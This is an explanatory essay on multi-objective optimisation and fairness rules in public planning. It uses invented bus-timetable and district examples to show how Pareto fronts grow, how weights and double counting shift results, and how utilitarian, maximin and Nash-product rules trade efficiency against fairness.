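A survey that asks parents how much money would make up for a dangerous walk to school may get angry refusals instead of figures. If the analyst discards those replies as unusable, the results will leave out some of the people who care most.

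Hard constraints suit such cases better than weights. The council can rule that no child under eight may walk along an unlit main road, and the computer discards every timetable that breaks the rule before it compares the rest. Nobody has to put a price on the child's safety, but the rule still raises the cost of the timetable, just as a tighter limit on the longest journey did for the town's buses. If the council sets too many hard constraints, it may find that no timetable satisfies them all, and then it has to make the trade-off it wanted to avoid.

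### Wishes that shrink to fit

People sometimes stop wanting what they can't have, and philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive. The philosopher Jon Elster described this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), using the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen drew attention to a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of the widows, who were generally more deprived.

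A similar effect could distort a town's bus survey. People in a village that lost its evening service 20 years ago may have arranged their lives around the loss and say they are satisfied. A formula that maximises satisfaction would then send the next evening bus elsewhere. Reference dependence makes this worse, because people with good services complain loudly about losing them while people with poor services ask for little. A satisfaction score can therefore favour the existing distribution of services even if everybody answers honestly.

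Sen's remedy is to look at what people are able to do as well as how they feel about it. The council could record whether each household can reach a hospital, a supermarket and an evening class without a car. But somebody has to decide which of these matter, possibly against the wishes of the people concerned. Some villagers may prefer quiet evenings at home, and the council can't reliably use a survey or a map to distinguish them from those who stay home because they no longer expect to get a bus.

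### The people who don't reply

Boston received fewer survey replies from schools with more disadvantaged pupils. An invented example shows how much this can matter. A district has 800 better-off families and 200 poorer ones. Of the better-off families, 400 reply, and 120 of them oppose an early start. Only 20 of the poorer families reply, and 16 of them oppose it. The unadjusted result is 136 opponents out of 420 replies, or 32 per cent.

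The district can correct for this by weighting each reply by the number of families it represents. Each better-off reply then counts as 2 families and each poorer reply as 10, which gives 240 + 160 = 400 opposed families out of 1,000, or 40 per cent.

Reweighting corrects each group's share of the result, but it adds no information about the poorer families, only 20 of whom replied. With so few replies, chance alone could easily put the figure for these families off by ten percentage points. The 20 who answered may also differ from the 180 who didn't, for instance because they had a free evening or read English comfortably. Hearing from the rest requires knocking on doors or asking through a trusted local group, which costs more than reweighting.

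### Two timetables with the same average

Even if every family answered accurately, two very different timetables could have the same average rating. Suppose a district has ten schools of equal size, and families at each school now rate their start time at 60 out of 100. The district is considering two new timetables, Gentle and Sharp.

| | Gentle | Sharp |
|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction | 66 | 66 |
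| Schools that gain | 5, by 16 points each | 9, by 12 points each |
| Schools that lose | 5, by 4 points each | 1, by 48 points |
| Lowest score | 56 | 12 |
| Total gain, with losses counted double | 40 | 12 |

Both timetables give the same average satisfaction, so maximising the average doesn't favour either. Counting losses double favours Gentle, which scores 80 − 2 × 20 = 40, while Sharp scores 108 − 2 × 48 = 12. A rule that no school may lose more than 10 points excludes Sharp. But Sharp is the better choice if the district wants as few schools as possible to lose out. If each school had one vote, Sharp would beat the present timetable by nine to one, while Gentle would tie with it.

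Families may also care about how others fare. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, use a standard model in which people are less satisfied the further others are ahead of them on average and also, usually to a somewhat lesser degree, the further others are behind. Suppose a school's score falls by 0.4 for each point that others are ahead on average, and by 0.3 for each point that they are behind. The average score then drops to 62.1 for Gentle and 61.8 for Sharp, so the two are still almost level even though one school under Sharp is 60 points behind all the others.

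Shirali and colleagues therefore also track the worst individual result. They divide what each person gets under one plan by what the same person gets under another, and report the largest ratio. For the present timetable compared with the new ones, this ratio is 60 / 56, or about 1.07, for Gentle and 60 / 12 = 5 for Sharp. In their model, taking people's dislike of inequality into account lowers total welfare only slightly, however many people there are. But the worst individual ratio can grow in proportion to the number of people, so even an objective designed to be fair may need a separate limit on individual losses.

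Publishing a table like this one, with a column for every group, lets people see such losses before the council votes. But each score is an average. A school that loses only 4 points may include a family whose child has serious medical needs, and the council will probably learn about that family only if it gives people a way to object.

The table also covers only one decision. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for public transport officials, warns that groups who repeatedly lose soon feel aggrieved, and advises officials to check who has lost before. A school could lose 4 points on start times, 4 when the district moves its bus stop and 4 when its after-school club closes. Each decision would stay within a 10-point cap, but the school would lose 12 points in total.

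## What happens to the trade-offs when more objectives are added

A council that gave each affected group its own objective could easily end up with ten or twenty instead of three. Even a fourth can change which options are dominated. In the invented town, Express dominated the Current timetable because it was cheaper and quicker on average, and its longest journey was the same. Suppose the council also counts the passengers whose bus would run at a different time. Current scores zero, which no new timetable can match, so Express no longer dominates it. All five timetables are now Pareto-optimal, so the dominance test doesn't rule out any of them.

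### How quickly the front fills up

The same is true of larger problems. Adding an objective can put many options on the Pareto front but hardly ever removes one, because an option can drop off only if another option tied with it on every earlier objective.

The size of the effect is easiest to calculate for random scores. Suppose there are n options and m objectives, no two options tie, and the objectives are independent, meaning that an option's score on one doesn't help predict its score on another. Let M(n, m) be the expected number of Pareto-optimal options.

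List the options from best to worst on one objective, such as cost. Only an option higher on the list can dominate the kth one, since every lower option costs more. The kth option is therefore Pareto-optimal if none of the cheaper ones beats it on all the other objectives. In other words, it has to be on the front of the first k options when we ignore cost. On average, M(k, m − 1) of those k options are on that front. Coming kth on cost makes an option neither more nor less likely to be one of them, because the objectives are independent, so its chance is M(k, m − 1)/k. Adding up these chances for the whole list gives

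M(n, m) = Σ M(k, m − 1)/k, for k from 1 to n

with M(n, 1) = 1, because only one option can be best on a single objective.

When two objectives are unrelated, the expected number of options that no other option beats on both is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or about 7 for 1,000 options. The equivalent number is 29 for three objectives, 157 for five and 765 for ten. For the town's five options and three objectives, the formula gives 3.3, and the actual number was four.

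The Pareto front grows as objectives are added because an option dominates another only if it is at least as good on every objective. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) show in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* that with m objectives, the chance that one of two random options dominates the other is 1/2^(m−1). That is one in four with three objectives and one in 512 with ten.

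Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, calculated how many objectives it takes for the test to stop working almost completely. Among n random options, hardly any is dominated once there are more than about 2.885 × ln n objectives. This threshold is about 20 objectives for 1,000 options and 40 for a million, so a planner can't restore the test by generating a few thousand more plans. Ilienko and Jin also quote a standard approximation for the size of the front with m objectives, (ln n)^(m−1)/(m−1)!, but it is accurate only when n is enormous. For 1,000 options and ten objectives, it gives 99 undominated options instead of 765.

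Real objectives are rarely independent. If two of them rise and fall together, such as fuel use and cost, an option that is better on one is usually better on the other, so dominance becomes more common. It becomes rarer if they conflict. Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues (2012), in *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes*, measured this on artificial problems with 18 yes-or-no decisions, which give 262,144 options. With five objectives and a correlation of 0.9 between each pair, about one option in 10,000 was Pareto-optimal, or roughly 26. With a correlation of −0.2, it was about one in ten, or roughly 26,000. That is close to the strongest conflict possible, because the pairwise correlations among five objectives can't all be below −0.25.

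A practical example falls between these extremes. *Knowledge Manifold Optimization for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a method for finding promising gaps in scientific knowledge. The method scored 441 grid points. With six objectives, 139 of these points were Pareto-optimal, compared with the 164 expected if the objectives had been independent. With four objectives, only 19 were, compared with an expected 55.

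A front can leave out the best option even when it includes most of the options. The dominance test needs a direction for every objective, either as high or as low as possible, but people often want something in between. If planners tell the computer to make a school's start time as late as possible, it ranks 9:30 above 8:15, although most parents in Boston preferred something near 8:15. In *Ordering Is Not Deciding*, Özer and Wolfert (2026) built six small problems with two measures each, and in some of them no choice of directions put the option that people liked best on the front. They recommend their own method, which adds up people's preferences before it searches.

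Their examples are evidence against using raw measures as objectives more than against the front itself. If the objective is how much people like a start time, the option with the highest weighted total is on the front for any positive weights. But groups that want different times then each need their own objective, which makes the list of objectives longer.

### More weights and more questions

Each new objective adds only one weight, but the number of ways to set the weights grows fast. With some methods, so does the number of questions that somebody has to answer.

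| Objectives | Pareto-optimal out of 1,000 random options | Sets of weights in steps of 0.1 | Pairs to compare | Numbers needed for all interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 | 66 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 157 | 1,001 | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | 765 | 92,378 | 45 | 1,022 |
| 20 | 999 | 20,030,010 | 190 | 1,048,574 |

The third column counts the possible sets of weights when each weight is a multiple of 0.1, zero included, and the weights add up to 1. If a computer takes a minute to find the best plan for one set, it takes about an hour to go through every set for three objectives and 64 days for ten, even with steps as coarse as 0.1.

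Some methods require people to compare every pair of objectives, which takes m(m − 1)/2 questions for m objectives. A resident might carefully answer the three questions needed for three objectives, but probably not the 45 needed for ten. An analyst who plots every objective against every other needs the same number of charts.

The last column applies if the value of one objective depends on another. Passengers may not care much about a fast bus unless it is also punctual, so doing well on both could be worth more than the two benefits added together. A weighted sum can't represent this. Allowing for every such effect with m objectives requires a value for each of the 2^m possible groups of objectives. Two of these values are fixed, at 0 for doing well on nothing and 1 for doing well on everything, which leaves 2^m − 2 to find. Ten objectives would require 1,022 values, which is more than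 anyone could be asked to provide, so analysts usually allow interactions only between pairs, or none at all.

### Counting one concern twice

Adding an objective that overlaps with an existing one also changes the balance between the others. Suppose the town's council has agreed on weights of 0.3 for cost, 0.3 for the average journey and 0.4 for the longest journey. Village wins with the lowest score, 0.45, ahead of Budget on 0.50 and Express on 0.55.

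An official then suggests adding fuel use, with a weight of 0.25. To keep the total at 1, the council multiplies each of the old weights by 0.75, which looks fair because it keeps them in the same proportions. But if fuel use rises exactly in line with cost across the five timetables, adding it counts the same differences twice. The weight on cost falls from 0.3 to 0.225, but fuel use adds 0.25, so together they now have a weight of 0.475.

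| Timetable | Score with three objectives | Score after adding fuel use |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.50 | **0.375** |
| Express | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Village | **0.45** | 0.59 |

Village drops from first to third, though nobody on the council has argued that cost should matter more. An objective less closely correlated with cost would have a similar but weaker effect.

If the council cares only about the fuel bill, this is the same mistake as giving separate weights to transport costs and the number of buses. If it also cares about pollution, the extra weight may be justified. The council can't tell these cases apart from a correlation, which shows only that two scores move together, so it has to ask what each weight is for.

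People who want a particular result can exploit the same effect. With equal weights on the three original objectives, Budget, Express and Village tie at 0.5. Suppose somebody splits one objective into two that give the same scores, and the council gives each of the four objectives a weight of 0.25. Splitting cost into fuel and wages makes Budget win with 0.375. Splitting the average journey into morning and evening makes Express win by the same margin, and splitting the longest journey makes Village win. Each proposal sounds like a request for more detail, so a councillor could decide which plan wins without mentioning weights.

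### How search programs cope

Once the weights are set, adding objectives creates little extra work for an optimiser. Allmendinger and colleagues calculated that the effort of scoring options with a single formula grows only in proportion to the number of objectives. Mapping the whole Pareto front is much harder than scoring options this way.

The program most often cited for this, NSGA-II, keeps a pool of options, creates new ones by changing and combining them, and discards dominated options first. If too many undominated options remain, it keeps those in the least crowded parts of the front, measuring crowding by the nearest neighbours on each objective separately. This works with two objectives, such as cost and speed, because ordering the undominated options from cheapest to most expensive also orders them from slowest to fastest, so neighbours on cost are also neighbours on speed. With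 three or more objectives, the order on one no longer determines the order on another. *Towards a Rigorous Understanding of the Population Dynamics of the NSGA-III* (2025) points out that an option can then appear completely crowded even when no other option is near it.

NSGA-III, the successor to NSGA-II, starts with a set of reference points spread across the range of possible scores. It repeatedly picks an option close to the point with the fewest chosen options so far, which keeps the pool spread out. *Runtime Analyses of NSGA-III on Many-Objective Problems* (2025) cites proofs that NSGA-II can already do far worse with three objectives than with two.

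Other recent results are more encouraging. *Hot off the Press* (2025) summarises proofs by Simon Wietheger and Benjamin Doerr that, on standard test problems, the running time of several such programs grows only in proportion to the size of the largest set of options in which none dominates another. *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization* (2026) found that a search could reach most Pareto-optimal options starting from options that were locally best on a single objective, and that this became more common as objectives were added.

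Researchers disagree about whether combining good options still helps when there are many objectives. Allmendinger and colleagues found in tests that, with more than 13 objectives, Pareto-optimal options had no more in common than random ones, so they expected blind combination to achieve little. But *On the Impact of Crossover in Many-Objective Optimization* (2026) points to experiments on many-objective problems in which it helped a great deal. Even if a faster program finds the 765 options sooner, the council will still have to choose one.

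### Cutting the list down

Planners can drop redundant objectives. *Low-Rank Multi-Objective Linear Programming* (2025) gives an exact test for linear problems, in which each extra unit of a decision changes each objective by a fixed amount. An objective is redundant if it is a sum of the others, each multiplied by a number that isn't negative. If the council already minimises fuel costs and wage costs, it doesn't need to minimise their total as well.

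Dropping an objective can hide a conflict, even when planners can calculate that objective from another. Suppose the council wants to spend less on drivers' wages and the drivers want to earn more. One figure determines the other exactly, but if the council drops the drivers' objective, the conflict disappears from the model.

When there is no exact formula, analysts often look at correlations. Lankaites Pinheiro, Landa-Silva and Atkin (2025), in *A Technique Based on Trade-off Maps to Visualise and Analyse Relationships*, use Kendall's coefficient. To calculate it for two objectives, count the pairs of options that both objectives rank in the same order, subtract the number they rank in opposite orders, and divide by the total number of pairs. The paper suggests that two objectives could be merged if their coefficient is above 0.5.

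A correlation near zero can hide a conflict between objectives. In one of their examples, two objectives conflict over half of the range and improve together over the other half, so the two effects cancel out. In another, no option scores above 50 on all three objectives, but the correlations between pairs are too weak to show the conflict. A bus service could have the same problem if it can be cheap and frequent, cheap and direct, or frequent and direct, but not all three. An analyst who looked only at pairs might drop one of the three objectives without noticing the conflict among them.

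*Knowledge Manifold Optimization for Scientific Discovery* used a milder version of this remedy. It stopped optimising for reliability and one other quantity but kept them as checks on the results, because they measured how far to trust a finding rather than how promising it was. This shrank the front from 139 points to 19. The drawback is that a point with excellent reliability but slightly lower promise no longer gets onto the front.

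Analysts can also reduce the number of comparisons by arranging the objectives in a hierarchy. Ten objectives could be split into a group of four about money, a group of three about journeys and a group of three about the environment. People then compare the groups in pairs, and the objectives within each group in pairs, which takes 15 comparisons instead of 45. An objective's final weight is its share within its group multiplied by the group's weight.

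This also protects against some double counting. If fuel use joins cost in a money group whose weight stays at 0.3, the two share that weight and Village still wins. But somebody has to decide whether fuel belongs under money or environment, and that choice can change the winner. Splitting a topic can also still give it an advantage, because people tend to give a topic more total weight when they see it broken into more items. And a good score for a whole group can hide a terrible score on one of its objectives.

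Turning some objectives into limits, as the constraint method does, leaves fewer objectives to optimise without dropping any completely. But if the limit on the longest journey is 90 minutes, the method treats 89 minutes and 60 minutes as equally good. Allmendinger and colleagues report that, in problems built from yes-or-no decisions, adding limits can also make the calculation considerably harder than optimising one objective without them.

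A strict order of priority needs no weights or limits. The computer finds the best options on the first objective and uses the second only to break ties. If cost comes first in the town, Budget wins, even if it were only one pound cheaper than Express and an hour slower. Planners often soften the rule by allowing some slack. If the council accepts any timetable within £1 million of the cheapest and then picks the shortest average journey, it gets Express. If it allows only £0.9 million, it gets Budget. The amount of slack is therefore, like a weight, a judgement about how much money a faster journey is worth.

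### How far the weights can move

The council can also keep all its objectives and test how much the exact weights matter. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, Budget beat Express with the lower score, 0.40 against 0.45. Moving weight d from cost to the average journey raises Budget's score to 0.40 + d and lowers Express's to 0.45 − 0.5d. The scores are equal when d is about 0.033, so reducing the cost weight from 0.5 to 0.46 in this way would change which timetable the council gets.

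Village's win under weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 is safer. The smallest transfer of weight between two objectives that changes the result is 0.133, from the longest journey to cost, which makes Budget the winner. If the councillors disagree only about the second decimal place of the weights, they can choose Village without settling the disagreement.

This test becomes less complete as objectives are added. Three objectives allow six ways to move weight from one to another, and ten allow 90. People can also be wrong about several weights at once. Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, a survey of methods for multi-criteria decision analysis, notes that exact weights are especially hard to give with many criteria. One of the methods it covers, SMAA, uses many sets of weights instead of one. In its basic form, a computer draws thousands of sets at random and counts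 how often each option ranks first.

In the town, Budget, Express and Village would each win a third of the time, because their scaled scores are the same three numbers in rotated order. The council would learn that the timetables themselves give it no reason to prefer one of these three. Middle would never win, just as it never wins under a weighted sum. The shares assume that every set of weights is equally plausible. If nearly everyone in the town thinks that cost should get at least half the weight, the analyst should draw only from sets that do this.

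### The case for keeping more objectives

All these remedies assume that a long list of objectives is a problem. A group of water-planning researchers around Patrick Reed, including Joseph Kasprzyk, Matthew Woodruff and Julianne Quinn, argues that a short list can be worse. They say planners who start with one or two objectives hide conflicts before anyone has seen them, and bias the choice towards whatever happens to score well under their formula.

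The town's timetables support them. Express is cheaper and faster on average than Village and Middle, so if the council drops the longest journey as an objective, only Budget and Express remain on the front. The councillors then never get to consider Village, the best timetable for the passenger with the longest ride. Merging objectives is less drastic but has a similar effect. If the planners replace the two journey objectives with the average of their scaled scores, where lower is better, Express gets 0.5 on both cost and journeys while Middle, the compromise option, gets 0.6 on both and drops off the front. The smaller front is easier to read only because the planners have already made part of the choice.

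Quinn, Reed, Giuliani and Castelletti found a more serious example in *Rival Framings* (2017), a study of the four largest reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin. The operators want to generate electricity, supply farms with water and protect Hanoi from floods. The researchers optimised the reservoirs several times, using different formulas for these goals. When they measured flood protection by expected damage, the resulting policies increased the risk of a catastrophic flood to generate more electricity.

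An invented example shows how an average can do this. Suppose one policy leads to a £20 million flood every ten years, and another prevents those floods but leads to a £1.5 billion disaster once in a thousand years. The expected damage is £2 million a year under the first and £1.5 million under the second, so the computer selects the second. If the planners also include the worst flood as an objective, both policies stay on the front and people can see what they are choosing between. But the extra objective has to be well chosen. Quinn and colleagues also tried formulas based on the worst case, and found them too unstable to represent the trade-offs well.

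In *Many-Objective Visual Analytics* (2013), Woodruff, Reed and Simpson compared designs for a family of light aircraft optimised with one, two and ten objectives. They showed how combining many concerns into one or two scores could bias the designer's decision. Because ten objectives produce far too many options to read as a list, they propose that designers explore the options with interactive charts, filter out the unacceptable ones, and change the objectives as they learn what is possible.

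That answer suits engineers who can spend weeks with the software better than a resident who has one evening for a public meeting. The case for a long list of objectives is strongest at the start, when leaving one out can remove options before anyone has seen them. Later, when the council is comparing the few remaining options, it can use a shorter list with less risk.

Scoring the finalists on every objective that the planners dropped is an easy precaution. If the town had searched without the longest journey, these scores would show that Express leaves somebody with a 100-minute ride. But the search would already have discarded Village, and to get it back the planners would have to restore the objective and search again.

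## Choosing a rule for sharing gains and losses among people

Even with Village back on the list, the council would still have to decide how much the passenger with the longest journey should count relative to everyone else. The weights on objectives set how much money a faster journey is worth, but not whose journey should get faster. In a weighted sum that includes the average journey, a minute saved on a ten-minute ride counts the same as a minute saved on a ninety-minute one, so the council needs another rule to divide benefits among people.

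Suppose the town can afford one improvement to its buses and has three plans to choose from. Planners have scored each plan's benefit to three districts, Centre, Suburb and Hill. Economists call such a score a utility. If the council can't agree on a plan, it loses the money and no district gains anything, so the disagreement point is zero for all three.

| Plan | Centre | Suburb | Hill | Sum | Product | Lowest |
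|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 | 2 | **22** | 192 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 7 | 4 | 20 | **252** | 4 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 180 | **5** |

None of these plans dominates another. Each of the last three columns corresponds to a well-known sharing rule, and each rule selects a different plan.

### Adding, multiplying and protecting the worst-off

The utilitarian rule selects the option with the highest total utility, W = Σuᵢ, which here is A. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for it. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), an overview for engineers, summarises his argument as showing that a weighted sum follows if individuals and society both choose rationally under risk, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. In simpler terms, somebody with an equal chance of being anyone in the town would want the highest average. The drawback is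 that the sum would be just as high if Centre got 20 points and the other districts got one each.

The maximin rule, W = min uᵢ, selects C because its worst-off district gets 5 points. Rawls argued for this standard on the grounds that people who didn't know their place in society would protect themselves against the worst one. But the rule puts no limit on how much the other districts may give up for this protection. It would still select C if another plan gave Centre and Suburb 1,000 points each and Hill 4.9. Maximin also ranks (5, 6, 6) and (5, 9, 9) equally. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on.

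The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies each party's gain over the disagreement point:

W = (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × (u₃ − d₃)

It selects B. One argument for it is that the parties' percentage gains and losses from any switch away from B add up to a net loss. Moving from B to A would raise Centre's score by 33 per cent and Suburb's by 14 per cent but cut Hill's by 50 per cent, for a total of −2 per cent. Moving to C gives a total of −23 per cent. Engineers who share out network capacity call this property proportional fairness. The product also falls to zero if any party gains nothing, however well the others do.

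### Rules between the extremes

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another rule in 1975. It compares each party's gain with the most that party could have gained, mᵢ, and makes the smallest of these fractions as large as possible:

W = min (uᵢ − dᵢ) / (mᵢ − dᵢ)

The most that Centre, Suburb and Hill can get is 12, 8 and 5 respectively. Hill gets only 40 per cent of its maximum under A, and Centre gets only 50 per cent under C. Under B every district gets at least 75 per cent, so B is best by this rule. The argument for the rule is that everybody should give up a similar share of the most they could have had.

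An ordered weighted average attaches weights to ranks instead of to particular people. The planners sort the scores from lowest to highest and give the lowest score the largest weight. With weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, the plans score 5.1, 5.6 and 5.4, so B wins. These weights give the average score multiplied by (1 − G), where G is the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. Equal weights turn the rule into the utilitarian sum, and putting all the weight on the lowest score turns it into maximin. *A Preference Elicitation Approach for the Ordered Weighted Averaging Criterion* (Baak, Goerigk and Hartisch, 2022) links weights of this kind to the Pigou-Dalton principle, which holds that moving a benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without changing the total or making the gap larger, never makes things worse. The council still has to choose the weights, and with 5/7,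 1/7 and 1/7, C would win instead of B.

The alpha-fairness family replaces this list of weights with one number, α:

W = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α), or Σ log uᵢ when α = 1

At α = 0, this rule is the utilitarian sum. At α = 1, it ranks plans as the Nash product does when the disagreement point is zero, because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product. The rule approaches maximin as α grows without limit. In the town, A ranks first if α is below about 0.58, C ranks first if α is above about 3.03, and B ranks first in between.

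An extra point for somebody with u points adds u^(−α) to W, so at α = 2 a point for a person with 3 points counts four times as much as a point for a person with 6. The council could therefore choose α by asking how many points it would be willing to take from the better-off person to give the other one more point.

Theorists have derived the family from axioms, basic conditions that a rule should meet. But *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, observes that the result depends largely on one of them, the "axiom of partition". Anyone who doubts that axiom has little reason to prefer this family to other compromises. The survey also describes rules that maximise the lowest score until doing so would lower everyone else's scores too much, and then maximise the sum of scores instead. It suggests that the switching point may be easier to interpret in practice than α.

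### Comparing one person's points with another's

So far in this example, we have assumed that a point in Hill is worth the same as a point in Centre. Suppose the scores came from questionnaires that ran from 0 to 5 in Hill and from 0 to 15 elsewhere. An official proposes tripling Hill's scores to match.

| Plan | Centre | Suburb | Hill, tripled | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
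| A | 12 | 8 | 6 | 26 | 576 | 6 |
| B | 9 | 7 | 12 | **28** | **756** | **7** |
| C | 6 | 6 | 15 | 27 | 540 | 6 |

When one district's scores are tripled, the plan selected by the sum changes from A to B, and the plan selected by maximin changes from C to B. The Nash product still selects B because the tripling triples every plan's product. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) shows the same contrast in a small game, where rescaling one player's utility changes the outcome's efficiency when it is measured by the sum but not when it is measured by the Nash product.

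Tripling is the right correction only if full marks on both forms represent the same benefit. The planners can't tell from the forms whether they do, because each resident only scored the options relative to each other. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison. The utilitarian sum requires the size of a point to be comparable between people, and maximin also requires the level of the scores to be comparable. If the planners added 10 points to all of Hill's scores, the sum would still select A, but maximin would switch from C to A because Hill would no longer be the worst-off district.

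If nobody can compare either the levels or the increments of different people's utilities, the only continuous formulas that meet a short list of basic conditions for every possible set of utilities are those that follow one person's wishes. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026), a study of how to share cuts in output among electricity producers, cites this impossibility result, which is due to Amartya Sen and others.

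The Nash product avoids this result by using one extra piece of information, the disagreement point, which sets each party's zero. It doesn't require a common unit. If the planners add 10 to Hill's scores, B still wins as long as they also add 10 to Hill's disagreement point, but A wins if they leave that point unchanged.

Planners often deal with different scales by normalising, which means rescaling everybody's scores to fit the same range. Different ways of doing this can lead to different plans. Dividing each district's scores by its highest score gives sums of 2.40 for A, 2.43 for B and 2.25 for C, so B wins. Setting each district's worst plan to 0 and its best to 1, as Boston's researchers did with parents' answers, gives 2.00, 1.67 and 1.00, so A wins. The winner changes because the first method treats each district's whole benefit as an equal stake, while the second counts only the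 gap between its best and worst plans.

This makes normalisation a moral choice. Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, consider normalisation harmless when scores only record each party's preferences, but not when they measure something valuable in itself, such as years of life, hours of delay or money. If a transplant would give one patient 20 more years and another patient 2, setting both maximums to 1 makes the 2 years count as much as the 20. Someone might defend that on the ground that each patient has one life to lose, but they need to make that argument openly.

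### Nash's axioms and the objections to them

Nash proved in 1950 that, for two parties, maximising the product of their gains is the only rule that meets four conditions. The proof assumes that any weighted average of two possible results is also possible. Three separate plans don't satisfy this assumption, but a council willing to draw lots between them could achieve these averages as expected results.

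Pareto optimality, which seems the safest of the four, requires the result to waste nothing. People asked to divide things sometimes prefer waste to inequality, as the three-item experiment below shows.

Symmetry requires the rule to treat parties alike if the model doesn't distinguish between them. But the model may leave out a difference that matters, such as the number of people in each district. Suppose the scores are benefits per resident and Centre has twice as many residents as each of the other districts. Counting Centre's score twice in the product gives 12 × 12 × 8 × 2 = 2,304 for A and 9 × 9 × 7 × 4 = 2,268 for B, so A now wins.

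Scale invariance requires that changing the units of one person's utility not change the result. This keeps a questionnaire's arbitrary scale from affecting the result, but it also discards real differences in how much people benefit. Suppose two patients share 12 doses of a vitamin, and the first absorbs three units from each dose while the second absorbs only one. The Nash product gives them six doses each, as it would if both absorbed the vitamin equally well, so the first gets 18 units and the second gets 6. Maximin gives three doses to the first patient and nine to the second, so that both get 9 units. Maximising the sum gives all 12 doses to the first patient.

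Nash's last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the result to stay the same when options that nobody chose disappear. Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected it. When the council divides its ten hours of evening service between two villages, the Nash product gives each village five. If a noise rule then limits the second village to five hours, the Nash result doesn't change, although the second village now gets everything it could have had and the first gets only half. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, each gets the same fraction of its maximum, which is 6 hours 40 minutes for the first village and 3 hours 20 minutes for the second.

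They replaced Nash's condition with monotonicity, the condition that a party shouldn't lose when its opportunities expand. But the second village could fairly complain about their rule too, because the village loses an hour and 40 minutes due to a limit on hours it wasn't going to get anyway.

### How the starting point shapes the result

So far the disagreement point has been zero for every district, but real parties rarely start from equal positions. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Xu and Luo, 2026) defines this point as the utility each party receives if the parties reach no agreement. In public services, the outcome without agreement is often the status quo.

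Suppose Centre already has a good service worth 6 points, which it keeps if the talks fail, while Suburb and Hill have nothing. The scores of the three plans stay the same. The product for A is now (12 − 6) × 8 × 2 = 96, and for B (9 − 6) × 7 × 4 = 84. C gives Centre no gain, so its product is zero. The rule now selects A instead of B, and Hill gets 2 points instead of 4 because Centre started better off.

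If two towns share a £100,000 grant and both get nothing without a deal, maximising the Nash product gives them £50,000 each. If one town would get £40,000 without a deal, it keeps that amount and the two split the remaining £60,000 equally, so it gets £70,000 and the other gets £30,000. The split is the same whether the £40,000 came from careful planning or from decades of favouritism.

This is a reasonable prediction of how parties bargain, since a party with little to lose by walking away can hold out for more. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) cites a proof that certain rational bargaining procedures approach the Nash solution, but expresses doubt that this makes the solution fair in general. In Boston, using the old timetable as the disagreement point would have had the same drawback as penalising losses relative to that timetable.

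The council could choose a different starting point, such as equal service for every district or a legal minimum. Some districts might then end up below their present level, and the people there would probably oppose the plan whichever starting point the planners had used. As a compromise, the council could measure gains from equal service and separately limit how far anyone may fall below their present level.

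### How much efficiency fairness can cost

Compared with A, plan B gives up 2 of 22 points, or 9 per cent, and C gives up 5, or 23 per cent. This percentage is called the price of fairness:

price = (highest possible sum − sum under the fair rule) / highest possible sum

In 2011, Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis calculated how far the Nash product and maximin rules can reduce the sum of everyone's gains below its maximum. For n parties, the reduction as a fraction of that maximum is at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n under the Nash product and 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under maximin. With ten parties, these limits are about 47 per cent for the Nash product and 67 per cent for maximin.

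| Parties | Most the Nash product can cost | Most maximin can cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 96.1% |

These limits hold only if utilities are bounded and never negative, any weighted average of two possible results is also possible, and every party could reach the same maximum if the others got nothing. The town's three plans don't meet the last two conditions. Cao and colleagues later found the exact limits for the Nash product, which are slightly lower, at 6.7 per cent for two parties and 46.7 per cent for ten. They also showed that the loss in total utility can be much larger when one party could gain far more than all the others.

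An invented road network shows where such a loss comes from. Ten bus routes use a road with three narrow bridges, each able to carry 120 buses a day. Three short routes cross one bridge each, and seven long routes cross all three. If utility is the number of buses on a route, the sum is highest when each short route gets 120 buses and the long routes get none, for a total of 360. Maximising the Nash product gives each short route 36 buses and each long route 12, for a total of 192, which is 46.7 per cent less. Maximin gives every route 15, for a total of 150. The totals under these two fairer rules are much lower because each bus on a long route takes the place of three on short routes.

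Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, extended the limits to every value of α. With ten parties and α = 0.5, their formula gives a maximum loss of about 34 per cent. They suggest that managers use the resulting curves to choose α before a dispute begins, because parties with competing interests are unlikely to agree on a value once they know how it affects them.

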